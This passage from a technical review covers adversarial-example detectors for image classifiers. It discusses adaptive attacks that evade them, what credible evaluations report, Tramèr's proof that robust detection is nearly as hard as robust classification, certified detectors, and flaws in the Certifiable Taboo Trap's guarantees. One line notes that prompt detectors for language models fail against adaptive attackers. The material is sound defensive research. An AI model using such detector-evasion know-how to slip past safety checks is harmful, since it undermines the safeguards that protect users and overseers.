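Two other ℓ∞ attacks gave almost the same results as PGD, but the ℓ2 attack got past the detector about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The ℓ2 attack also had a larger budget on those datasets, since the ℓ∞ budget limits changes to a 32 × 32 image to an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The detector did better on STL-10, possibly because its images are 96 × 96 at full size, which spreads the same ℓ2 budget over nine times as many pixel values.

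Training on joint attacks still helped a lot. Four detectors that lacked this training, including one based on the classifier's confidence, missed 97% to 100% of ℓ∞ attacks designed to fool them. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed this training from their own system in one CIFAR-10 test, its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

The verifier's results make it harder to assume that training on joint attacks generally produces a detector that catches nearly everything. They don't refute Lapid and colleagues' figures, which are for RADAR, a different detector. The verifier also classified only 86% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 93% for the original classifier, although the system never outputs the verifier's answers.

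### Adaptive tests in 2025 and 2026

Papers on new image detectors now often include an adaptive test, but some of these tests repeat old mistakes. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) adapts a detector built for one classifier to work with another. Its adaptive attack used a weighted sum of two goals, fooling the classifier and fooling the detector, each with a weight of 1. Over all the tests, the detector had an average AUC of 0.88 and an accuracy of 71% at a fixed threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far never varied the weights, so a better-balanced attack might lower both figures considerably.

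*SpaNN* (2025), a detector for adversarial patches, was tested more thoroughly. The researchers tried seven weights between 0 and 0.95, made five patches for each, and ran the same patches against rival detectors. SpaNN caught more of them than its rivals did, even though the patches were designed to evade SpaNN. But the test gives little evidence of how the rivals would do against patches designed to evade them.

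*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies detection to models that handle both images and text. Its detector, trained on PGD images, also recognised several attacks that weren't in its training data. This is useful, but those attacks weren't designed to evade the detector. The evaluation also includes an attacker who knows about the detector.

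*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for deployed models of this kind. Like image detectors, detectors of adversarial prompts for language models often do well against known attacks but much worse against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### What a credible evaluation has to report

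The recommendations from 2017 and 2020 still apply, and the recent tests show why. A credible evaluation of a detector should report:

- **The TPR under an adaptive attack, with the FPR at the same threshold.** Carlini and Wagner recommend giving at least the TPR at an FPR of 1%. An AUC or an overall accuracy can't replace it.
- **How the attack balances its two goals.** If it uses a weighted sum, the researchers should try many weights, and also an attack that doesn't depend on a fixed weight.
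- **How often the attack fools the classifier, and whether every image stays within the budget.** In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked both. Otherwise, a high detection rate may only reflect a feeble attack.
- **Whether a longer search does better.** When Tramèr and colleagues doubled the number of steps and added ten random restarts against the per-class detectors, accuracy fell by only one more point, which suggested that their attack was close to its limit.
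- **Results at several budgets.** If attacks succeed less often as ε grows, the attack needs fixing before anyone can judge the detector.
- **Results on more than one dataset and norm.** MNIST alone is not enough, and a detector trained on ℓ∞ attacks may miss almost every ℓ2 attack.
- **An attack designed separately for each rival detector.** Images built to fool one detector don't give a fair measure of another.

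Tramèr and colleagues suggest putting results against attackers who don't know about the defence in an appendix, as a check that simple attacks fail. They also advise against using their own attacks as a standard test, because a designer can always build a weak defence that stops any particular attack.

Other researchers need the code and the trained models to look for a better attack. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven of the ten detectors in their 2017 evaluation, even after asking for it, and had to rebuild those detectors before testing them.

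## Why robust detection is about as hard as robust classification

Building a strong adaptive attack takes skill and usually requires the detector's code. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, offers a way to check a detector's claims without either. He proves that anyone with a detector that withstands changes of size ε can build a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2. Researchers have tested robust classifiers more carefully than detectors, and know roughly how good the best classifiers are. If a detector's claimed results imply a classifier far better than any known, the claim is probably wrong.

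### Robust risk with detection

The proof treats the model and its detector as one system f, which gives each input a label or refuses it (written ⊥). A clean input x with true label y counts as a failure in either of two cases:

- The system refuses x or gives it a wrong label.
- Some input x̂ within ε of x gets a wrong label, and the system does not refuse it.

The robust risk with detection is the share of clean inputs that fail:

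R = E[ max over x̂ within ε of x of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ].

The term 1{…} is 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over clean inputs.

Suppose out of 100 clean images, the system refuses 5 and mislabels 6. For another 19, an attacker could find an altered copy that gets a wrong label and passes the detector. The robust risk is 30%, and the robust accuracy with detection is 70%. A system that refuses everything has a risk of 100%, so a system can't score well just by refusing more inputs.

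For a classifier that can't refuse, the robust risk is the share of clean inputs x for which it mislabels x or some other input within the budget.

### From a detector to a classifier

Given a detector with robust risk β at distance ε, Tramèr builds a classifier that handles an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts, and return that input's label.
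3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

This classifier's robust risk at distance ε/2 is at most β. If the detector does not fail on a clean input x, it accepts x, and any label it gives within ε of x is correct. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is correct. If the detector refuses x̂, the search always finds an accepted input, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂. Any input x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, and therefore within ε of x, so its label is also correct. The classifier can therefore fail only on clean inputs where the detector fails too.

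An example with inputs on a line shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the only clean inputs are 0, which belongs to class A, and 10, which belongs to class B. The detector answers A below 2 and B above 8, and refuses everything from 2 to 8. It withstands changes of up to 8, since an attacker who starts at 0 and moves at most 8 never reaches an input that the detector labels B.

If an attacker moves an input from 0 to 4, the detector refuses it. The classifier then searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted inputs only below 2, and correctly returns A. If the attacker moves the input to 7 instead, the detector is still right to refuse it, but the classifier now searches from 3 to 11. The only accepted inputs in that range are above 8 and belong to class B, so the classifier wrongly returns B.

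Coding theory has the same factor of two. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise turns 000 into 011, the receiver can detect the error because 011 is not a valid message, but correcting it to the nearest valid message gives 111, which is wrong. If noise turns 000 into 001, the nearest valid message is 000, which is right. This code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's parallel, clean images are the valid messages and the attacker's changes are the noise.

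### From a classifier to a detector

The converse starts from a classifier with robust risk β at distance ε/2 and builds a detector from it. The detector runs the classifier on an input x̂, then searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any input that the classifier labels differently. If there is one, the detector refuses x̂. Otherwise it returns the classifier's label.

If the classifier gives the correct label y to everything within ε/2 of a clean input x, the detector finds no disagreement around x, so it accepts x and labels it correctly. An attacker may then move x by up to ε, to x̂. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of x, so the classifier labels it y. That point is also within ε/2 of x̂, so if the classifier gives x̂ a different label, the detector's search can find the disagreement, and the detector refuses x̂. The detector's robust risk at ε is therefore also at most β.

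Tramèr states this result for any distance metric, but the proof needs a point halfway between two inputs. Such a point always exists under the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms if pixels can take any value. It may not exist if distance is the number of changed pixels, because no image lies halfway between two that differ in only one pixel.

Suppose a classifier on the number line answers A below 5 and B from 5 upwards, and withstands changes of 4. The detector built from it refuses everything from 1 up to 9, so it catches an input moved from 0 to 8. It would also refuse a clean class A input at 3, which the classifier labels correctly.

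The first construction keeps the detector's accuracy on clean inputs, but the second refuses enough of them to lower clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy. A classifier that is right on 94% of clean images and 74% of attacked ones would become a detector that answers only 74% of clean images correctly and refuses most of the rest.

A method that proves a classifier's answer is constant around an input can replace the exhaustive search. Wong and Kolter (2017) used their certified classifier this way in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. The resulting detector catches every adversarial example within the budget but may also flag some clean inputs.

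### What the search costs, and why the result still matters

Nobody could run the first construction on real images. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, so it would have to search up to about 10^2,900 images. A search that followed the detector's gradients would be faster, but it might miss an input the detector accepts. Tramèr thinks an efficient version of the proof is implausible, at least with this approach.

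The construction needs no extra training data, though, because it uses the trained detector as it is. Tramèr therefore finds the implied classifier surprising even though it is slow, since a lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than a lack of computing power does. He cites a proof by Schmidt and colleagues (2018) that, for one artificial task, a robust classifier needs more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors come from failing to generalise to new images.

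This evidence isn't proof, and on some tasks the obstacle is computational. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) constructed a classification task for which a robust classifier exists but is computationally hard to learn, under a standard cryptographic assumption. Tramèr's theorem doesn't show that detection is hard on that task, because a good detector would imply only a slow classifier, which may well exist. Tramèr replies that such tasks are unnatural, and that some efficient method must exist for ordinary images because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs.

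The line between data and computation has also become less clear since 2022. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, raised the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about three percentage points, using more computation and 300 million synthetic images. But they predict that robust accuracy under current training methods would level off near 90% even with unlimited computation. From a small human study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of attacked images, so some of the remaining "errors" may be reasonable answers.

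### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Few papers report robust risk with detection, so for most he estimated the robust accuracy from three figures that they do report:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + share of attacks missed + error on clean images).

On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 4.0, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues (2021) had a false positive rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and had a clean error of 5%. Subtracting these three rates from 100% gives a robust accuracy of at least 56%, which implies that a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy exists at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had 10%. The 56% estimate is cautious because adding the error rates counts an image twice if it causes two kinds of error.

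The same detector's claim on MNIST was even stranger, because its budget of 8.9 was much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of a different class. An attacker with that budget can usually replace a 3 with a real image of a different digit, and a detector would have to reject a clean image to stop the attack.

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than the best known. Nine of them, including feature squeezing and NIC, implied an improvement of more than ten percentage points. Tramèr describes all 12 as far beyond the state of the art, but this is too strong for the other three, one of which implied an accuracy of 7% when the best known was 5%.

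Applying the check also means treating results against fixed attacks as claims about the worst case, but some designers claimed only to detect the attacks they tested. If their detectors fail the check, the test results can't hold against an attacker who adapts.

Passing isn't good evidence of robustness either. An adaptive attack had already defeated one of the two detectors that passed, the 2019 noise test by Roth and colleagues. The claimed robustness was modest enough to be plausible, but the test did not achieve it.

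### The check with current classifiers

The comparison needs updating as classifiers improve. RobustBench, a leaderboard that tests robust classifiers with a standard set of attacks, lists 73.71% as the best known robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, achieved by Bartoldson and colleagues' model. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a model that isn't on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the leaderboard, gives a best figure of 87.28% for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, but its newest CIFAR-10 models date from 2024.

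These budgets rarely match the ones the theorem requires, but they still set limits, because a classifier can't do better at 10/255 than at 8/255. Eight of the 14 detectors came with claims about CIFAR-10: NIC and the detectors by Yin, Feinman, Miller, Raghuram, Roth, Lee and Li, each with colleagues.

| Detector | Its budget ε | Accuracy implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 in Tramèr's check | Best classifier at ε/2 now |
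|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | ℓ2, 1.7 | 90% | 66% | at most 87% |
| Feinman | ℓ2, 2.7 | 43% | 36% | at most 87% |
| Miller | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% | at most 87% |
| Raghuram | ℓ2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% | at most 87% |
| NIC | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96% | 85% | at least 87% |
| Roth | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% | at least 79% |
| Lee | ℓ∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% | at most 75% |
| Li | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80% | 44% | at most 75% |

The claims of Yin, Lee and Li still imply classifiers better than any known. NIC's claim requires a classifier that is right on 96% of images under attack, while Wu and colleagues' best models are right on 96% to 97% of clean images. The new figures concern budgets too small to settle whether the claims of Feinman, Miller and Raghuram also imply classifiers better than any known. Feinman's claim may no longer be remarkable, because it implied an accuracy only seven points above that of the best classifier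 in Tramèr's check, and the best accuracy at 8/255 has risen by more than seven points since 2021.

The same check also applies to newer detectors. RADAR, which Lapid and colleagues trained on joint attacks, let through 1% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at an FPR of 5% and a budget of 16/255. If its classifier gets 6% of clean images wrong (an assumed but ordinary figure), its robust accuracy with detection is at least 88%. That implies that a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255 exists, which is about 13 points above the best known and close to the level where Bartoldson and colleagues expect progress to stop. Both this implication and the odd way RADAR's results varied with the budget are reasons to suspect that a better attack on it exists.

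There is no such reason to doubt the results for Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier. It caught 39% of ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 8/255, at a false positive rate of 5%, and was paired with a classifier that was wrong on 7% of clean images. These figures imply an accuracy of only 27% at 4/255.

### Training a certified detector together with its classifier

A certified detector's results don't depend on the strength of an attack, so they are a better test of whether detection is about twice as easy. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably robust classification of adversarial examples with detection*, give a network an extra "abstain" class and train it to classify and detect at the same time. The network rejects an input when the abstain class scores highest.

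To certify an image with true class y, they have to show that no wrong class k can win anywhere within the budget. An ordinary certified classifier needs the score z_y to stay above z_k for every altered copy. With the extra class, it is enough that either z_y or the abstain score z_a stays above z_k:

min over all altered copies of max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0, for every wrong class k.

Checking every copy is impossible, so the method uses interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each activation whatever the attacker does within the budget. The method then searches for a weighted average of the two differences that stays positive over the whole range. When that average is positive, at least one of the two differences must be positive too.

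Suppose the true class is "cat", the wrong class is "dog", and one activation h can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Let cat's lead over dog be 1 − 2h, and abstain's lead over dog be 2h − 0.5. Neither lead is always positive, since cat loses to dog when h is 1 and abstain loses to dog when h is 0. But their average is always 0.25, so at least one lead is positive for every h, and dog can never win. The clean image might have h = 0.1, which gives the answer "cat". If an attacker pushes h up to 1, the network abstains.

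Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, set out the training objective:

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_natural.

The first term is the worst-case error within the budget when only the true label counts as right. The second is the worst-case error when abstaining also counts as right, and the third is the ordinary error on clean images. Nobody can compute the worst cases exactly, so training minimises upper bounds on them that also come from the intervals.

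Tramèr compared this detector with a certified classifier that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020. By the converse theorem, the classifier's certified accuracy at ε/2 is also what a slow detector could achieve at ε:

| Detector's budget, ℓ∞ | Predicted from the classifier at half the budget | Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 39% | 36.4% |
| 16/255 | 33% | 32.1% |

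The theorem explains why the classifier at half the budget is the right comparison, but it doesn't imply that the numbers should be so close. Tramèr concedes that it is less informative about certified systems, because slow computation clearly helps there. With unlimited time, anyone could certify a robust classifier by checking every possible input. Similarities between the methods probably also contribute to the close match. Both train small networks with interval bounds, and loose bounds lower the certified accuracy of both. The trained detector's practical advantage is that it needs no exhaustive search.

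At the same perturbation budget, being able to refuse inputs helped only a little. RobustBench lists the 2020 classifier's provable accuracy as 32.2% at 8/255, about four percentage points lower than the detector's. Both systems classify fewer than 45% of clean images correctly.

Baharlouei and colleagues later gave the network several abstain classes, since one may not cover every kind of adversarial image. With no other change, most adversarial images ended up in a few of these classes, and a shallow network with ten did worse than one with a single abstain class. They fixed this with a penalty for leaving classes idle, and report a gain of more than five points in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for various budgets. Adding that gain to 36.4% would give slightly more than the predicted 39%. This would be consistent with the theorem, but would imply that there is a slow classifier somewhat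 better than the one from 2020.

### What the theorem leaves open

Tramèr concludes that the option to refuse does not help robustness, "or at least, not much". But halving the budget can raise robust accuracy considerably. In 2021, the best CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without extra real images had a robust accuracy of about 65% at 8/255 and 79% at 4/255. The theorem would therefore have allowed a detector at 8/255 to beat the best classifier at that budget by about 14 points. It rules out only much larger gains, unless classifiers improve as well.

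The theorem also counts a system as failing if a bad input exists, whether or not anyone can find it. A defender who relies on a secret or on the attacker's limited resources wants only to make such inputs hard to find. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) defines security for a server that can abstain so that an attacker wins only if they can find a harmful change with more than negligible probability.

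Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study a defender who publishes a model but keeps a private string for deciding which inputs to flag. They prove that every learnable classification task has either an attack that beats all defenders or a defence that withstands all attackers, where the opponents are limited to roughly the square root of the computation available to the winning side. The guarantee is weak in practice, though. In one of their examples, the defence guarantees only that the error on the attacker's inputs stays below 54% or that the rate of flagging differs from the normal rate by at least 0.001.

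Tramèr's detector also judges each input separately and keeps no record of earlier ones. An attacker without the model's weights may have to send thousands of similar queries to find one adversarial example, so a system that keeps a history could detect the search. Judging many inputs together can also help. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) cite a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for certain problems, a system that sees all the test inputs before answering and can refuse some achieves guarantees that are otherwise impossible. Goldwasser and colleagues' method did badly against strong attacks on deep networks, but Palumbo and colleagues report much better robust accuracy with their own way of combining refusal with seeing all the inputs first.

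The theorem does not cover adversarial patches because patch size is not a proper distance. The proof requires two perturbations of size ε/2 to combine into one of size at most ε, but two patches in opposite corners do not combine into one slightly larger patch.

The result also concerns models that choose from a fixed list of labels. When a system generates text, an input can have many acceptable answers, and detecting a bad input may not be as hard as answering it well. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the model's answers with extra computation.

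## The Certifiable Taboo Trap: thresholds set by interval bounds

The original Taboo Trap set each threshold at a percentile of the activations that training images produced, which proves nothing about images that nobody has run through the model. In *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tried to give the thresholds a firmer basis by calculating how high an activation can go for any input in a given range. Their method, the Certifiable Taboo Trap (CTT), does this with interval bound propagation, which also underlies most work on provably robust classifiers.

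### Interval bound propagation, step by step

Interval bound propagation starts with a lowest and highest value for every input number and works out a lowest and highest value for every activation, one layer at a time. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give the rules. For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b, it is easiest to describe each range by its midpoint μ and its radius r, which is half its width:

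new μ = Wμ + b, new r = |W| r.

Here |W| is the table of weights with all minus signs removed. The radii can only add up, because the calculation assumes that every input takes its worst extreme value. Many networks then apply a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of the range gives the new range.

Take a network with two inputs, where x₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.4 and 0.8. Its first layer has two units, a and b, and its second layer has one, t:

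- a = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- b = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- t = ReLU(b − a)

The inputs x₁ and x₂ have midpoints 0.4 and 0.6, and both have radius 0.2. For 2x₁ − x₂, the midpoint is 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and the radius is 2 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the range is −0.4 to 0.8. After the ReLU, a lies between 0 and 0.8. For x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, the midpoint is 0.5 and the radius is 0.4, so b lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

In the second layer, b − a has a midpoint of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and a radius of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Its range is −0.7 to 0.9, so t lies between 0 and 0.9.

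This bound is correct but loose. t would reach 0.9 only if b were 0.9 while a was 0. But b reaches 0.9 only when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ is 0.8, and then a is 0.4 and t is 0.5. The highest value t can take is 0.7, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.8. The bound is loose because the calculation treats a and b as if they varied independently, when both depend on the same two inputs.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) gives an example in which this matters more. A small network classifies every point in three neighbouring intervals correctly, but interval propagation gives the same output range, −1 to 1, for all three, so it cannot prove the network's robustness.

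Researchers accept the looseness because deciding exactly whether a network is robust around an input is NP-complete, whereas the interval bounds take about as much computation as running the network twice. Training can also make the bounds tighter. Gowal and colleagues draw a box of radius ε around each training image, propagate it through the network, and train on the worst scores the bounds allow, which are the lowest for the right class and the highest for the wrong classes. They raise ε slowly from zero. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, their network was provably right on 32% of test images. On ImageNet photographs shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, it was provably right on only 6%, even with ε = 1/255.

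*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that the best certified training methods are still based on interval bounds. The resulting networks are generally far less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. Some newer methods no longer propagate the whole box during training. SABR, for example, propagates a smaller box inside it, so the bounds computed during training don't prove that the network is robust across the whole box. Researchers then certify the finished network with a slower, more exact method.

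### From bounds to thresholds: lite, loose and strict

Certified classifiers compute their bounds from a small box around one image. CTT's threshold has to hold for all clean inputs, so its bounds have to start from each pixel's natural range, meaning the range of values it takes across the training images, such as 0.2 to 0.6. Propagating these ranges through the network gives the limits of each activation when every pixel stays in its natural range.

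The owner picks some activations to watch and keeps the choice secret, as with the taboos in the original method. The owner computes the bounds once, before deployment. After deployment, the detector only compares each watched activation with its threshold.

CTT comes in three versions, which ask progressively more of the model:

- **Lite** leaves the trained model alone and places thresholds using the bounds it already has. A clean input inside the natural range can't cross such a threshold, so lite should raise no false alarms on inputs of that kind.
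- **Loose** retrains the model to keep the watched activations below their thresholds on natural data. It aims at the same protection against false alarms with thresholds low enough to catch more attacks.
- **Strict** also requires that inputs altered by ε push a watched activation over its threshold. It is the version meant to guarantee detection.

Both retrained versions need a loss that combines the ordinary classification error with a penalty on the bounds. Write u for the upper bound of a watched activation over the natural range, α for its threshold, and l_adv for its lower bound over adversarial inputs. A penalty that expresses loose's aim is max(0, u − α), which is zero once no natural input can cross the threshold. Strict's aim needs a second term:

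max(0, u − α) + max(0, α − l_adv).

This sum is zero only if the threshold is at least as high as everything a natural input can produce and no higher than anything an adversarial input can produce. The bounds are differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient-based training can reduce penalties like these, which it could not do with the original Taboo Trap's count of violations.

As with the original taboos, secrecy offers little protection against someone who has copied the model. An attacker who has the weights and a rough idea of the training data can compute the natural bounds for every activation. In loose and strict, the watched activations probably stand out, because retraining gives them much tighter bounds than neighbouring activations.

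### Can one threshold separate clean inputs from adversarial ones?

*Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* claims certifiable guarantees of detecting adversarial inputs for certain ℓ∞ sizes, assuming that the test and training data have the same distribution. This is a no-miss guarantee, in the terms used so far. The two-layer example shows why interval propagation alone can't provide it.

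An attacker who starts from a clean input and changes each number by at most ε ends up somewhere in the natural range widened by ε. With ε = 0.1, the bounds become:

| Quantity | Natural range | Range widened by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| x₂ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| a | 0 to 0.8 | 0 to 1.1 |
| b | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.1 |
| t, interval bound | 0 to 0.9 | 0 to 1.1 |
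| t, values it can really take | 0 to 0.7 | 0 to 0.85 |

To guarantee no false alarms, the owner has to set the threshold for t at 0.9 or higher. To guarantee catching every input in the widened range, the threshold would have to be below 0, so no threshold can do both. The same conflict arises in other examples because the widened range always contains the natural range, so its lower bound can never be above the natural lower bound, let alone the natural upper bound.

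Training doesn't remove the difficulty either. If l_adv comes from the widened range, the two penalties add up to at least u − l_adv at any threshold. To bring that difference to zero, training has to make the activation constant over the natural range and no lower anywhere else in the widened range. An altered input inside the natural range then produces the same activation as a clean one, so no threshold can tell the two apart.

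The table also shows how a loose bound weakens the lite version. The threshold is 0.9, but t never actually rises above 0.85 for any input in the widened range, so the detector raises no false alarms and catches no attacks.

In an image classifier, the gap can be much larger. Suppose a first-layer unit looks at a 3 × 3 patch of a colour image, which has 27 numbers, with 14 weights of 0.1 and 13 of −0.1. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the unit's upper bound is 1.4. It reaches 1.4 only if every number with a positive weight is 1 and every number with a negative weight is 0, a pattern that hardly any photograph contains. A plain mid-grey patch produces 0.05. An attacker who may change each number by up to 8/255 can add at most 0.085 to that, which leaves the activation far below the threshold.

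### What a detection guarantee would need

A guarantee of detection has to bound the adversarial inputs separately, without including the natural ones. One way is to cut the part of the widened range that lies outside the natural range into strips, one on each side of each input coordinate. In one strip, x₁ runs from 0.6 to 0.7 while x₂ can be anything. The example has four strips, and a CIFAR-10 image has 6,144. The owner would propagate each strip separately and check that some watched activation is certain to exceed its threshold.

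This can be done. Consider the unit

d = ReLU(x₁ − 0.6) + ReLU(0.2 − x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 0.8) + ReLU(0.4 − x₂).

Interval propagation proves that d is exactly 0 throughout the natural range, and d is positive everywhere outside it. But d only checks whether an input number has left its usual range, which can be done without a neural network.

The strips must also leave a small gap around the natural range, because an activation can't jump as its input crosses the edge. Mirman and colleagues prove a related result that no ReLU network can classify three points on a line with alternating labels so that interval propagation proves every region around them correct, right up to where the regions meet. A watched activation that must be high, then low, then high again as an input passes through its natural range has the same alternating pattern. Leaving gaps between the regions avoids this theorem,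 but certification can still fail. For networks with one hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues also show that if points with alternating labels are 2 apart, interval propagation can't certify nine of them with a radius of 0.5 each, although a robust network of that kind exists.

A more serious problem is that adversarial examples can stay inside the natural range. In the example, an attacker can change the clean input (0.5, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.6). Each number changes by 0.1, and both inputs are inside the natural range. If no natural input can cross the threshold, this altered input can't cross it either.

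For photographs, the natural range usually covers practically every valid image. In CIFAR-10, for example, almost any pixel position is close to black in some of the 50,000 training images and close to white in others. A threshold that is safe for the whole range would therefore flag practically nothing.

The strict claim therefore needs a much finer description of what counts as clean than a range for each pixel. The owner could use a tiny box around each training image, but a new photograph almost never matches a training photograph that closely in every pixel, so it would fall outside all the boxes and the guarantee against false alarms would not cover it. *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection* assumes, for its guarantee, that clean test images resemble clean training images. This assumption doesn't provide the finer description, and it doesn't restrict what adversarial images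 do to the watched activations.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues avoid the problem in their network with an "abstain" class, because their certificate requires only that the network assign no wrong class to images near a given one. The network need not abstain on an altered image that it still classifies correctly. Strict's threshold, by contrast, has to separate altered images from clean ones even when the answer hasn't changed, and those altered images are the hardest to separate.

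### Detection rates on digits, clothes and photographs

In Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues' tests on MNIST, lite flagged only 1% to 2% of the images from most attacks, as one would expect from wide bounds on an ordinary network. Loose and strict both flagged over 90%. Lite uses the bounds without retraining, so retraining evidently matters far more than the calculation of the bounds.

MNIST's blank borders probably make this kind of detector look good, because any attack that brightens a border pixel takes it out of its natural range. They did the same for the image-PCA detector that Carlini and Wagner broke. CTT was also tested on FashionMNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes in the same format. Coats and trousers fill more of the frame than digits do, so fewer pixels are always black. FashionMNIST is still much easier than CIFAR-10, where the background can be anything.

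On CIFAR-10, strict gave very different results for two standard attacks, at an FPR of 3.0%:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | ε | Flagged by strict |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.02 | 96.4% |
| BIM | 0.01 | 10.9% |

BIM changes each pixel by at most half as much as FGSM does here, and it takes many small steps instead of one. Either difference could explain the lower detection rate, and the original Taboo Trap also missed small changes most often. BIM needs more computation than FGSM but no knowledge of the detector, so an attacker can use it without discovering which activations the owner watches.

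The BIM figure is poor even compared with detectors that have no proof. Strict flagged these images less than four times as often as it flagged clean ones. If 100 out of a million inputs were BIM images of this kind, the detector would catch about 11 of them and raise about 30,000 false alarms.

Neither attack tried to evade the detector, yet strict misses 89% of the BIM images. An attacker who deliberately kept the activations low would probably evade it even more often.

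### What the false alarms reveal

Strict wrongly flagged about 300 of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10, an FPR of 3.0%. The FPR would have been exactly zero if the thresholds were above every value that inputs in the natural range can produce and the test images stayed in that range. In their own comparison, Zhang and colleagues list an FPR of 6.4% for loose on CIFAR-10, and 1.6% and 1.1% for loose and strict on MNIST.

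Either some clean test images fell outside the range that the proof assumes, or the thresholds were lower than a valid proof would allow. On CIFAR-10, the first explanation is hard to believe if the range is a range of pixel values, since practically every valid picture lies inside it. FGSM images are valid pictures too, so thresholds that were safe for the full pixel range could not have caught 96.4% of them. The thresholds must have depended on something narrower, such as the activations that training images typically produce.

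A guarantee for thresholds of that kind requires more than assuming that test data have the same distribution as training data, because two samples from the same distribution rarely have the same maximum. Suppose the owner sets a threshold at the highest activation among n clean images, then tests a new clean image from the same source. Each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to have the highest activation, so the new one has about a 1 in n + 1 chance of exceeding the threshold. For 50,000 images and one watched activation, that is 0.002%. With 1,000 watched activations, the chance that at least one exceeds its threshold can be as high as 2%.

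That calculation also assumes that the model treats the n images like any others. If the owner has retrained the model to keep activations low on exactly those images, they can expect more false alarms on new ones. The owner can reduce this effect by setting the final thresholds on clean images not used in training, but this gives an estimate of how often false alarms occur, not a proof that they never do.

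The assumption is even weaker outside a benchmark, where inputs often come from a different source than the training data. CIFAR-10's test images come from the same collection as its training images, about as close a match as an owner could hope for, and 3.0% still set off the alarm.

### A budget smaller than one step of a pixel

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues retrained their models with ε values of 0.003 and 0.0001. An ordinary image file stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel is therefore 1/255, or about 0.0039, which is larger than both ε values.

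For images stored this way, a no-miss guarantee at ε = 0.003 would cover no altered images, because no two different 8-bit images are within 0.003 of each other. If an attacker added 0.003 to a pixel and saved the file, the pixel would either stay the same or change by 0.0039, depending on how the software rounds. A change of 0.0001 is about one-fortieth of a step and would normally be lost to rounding.

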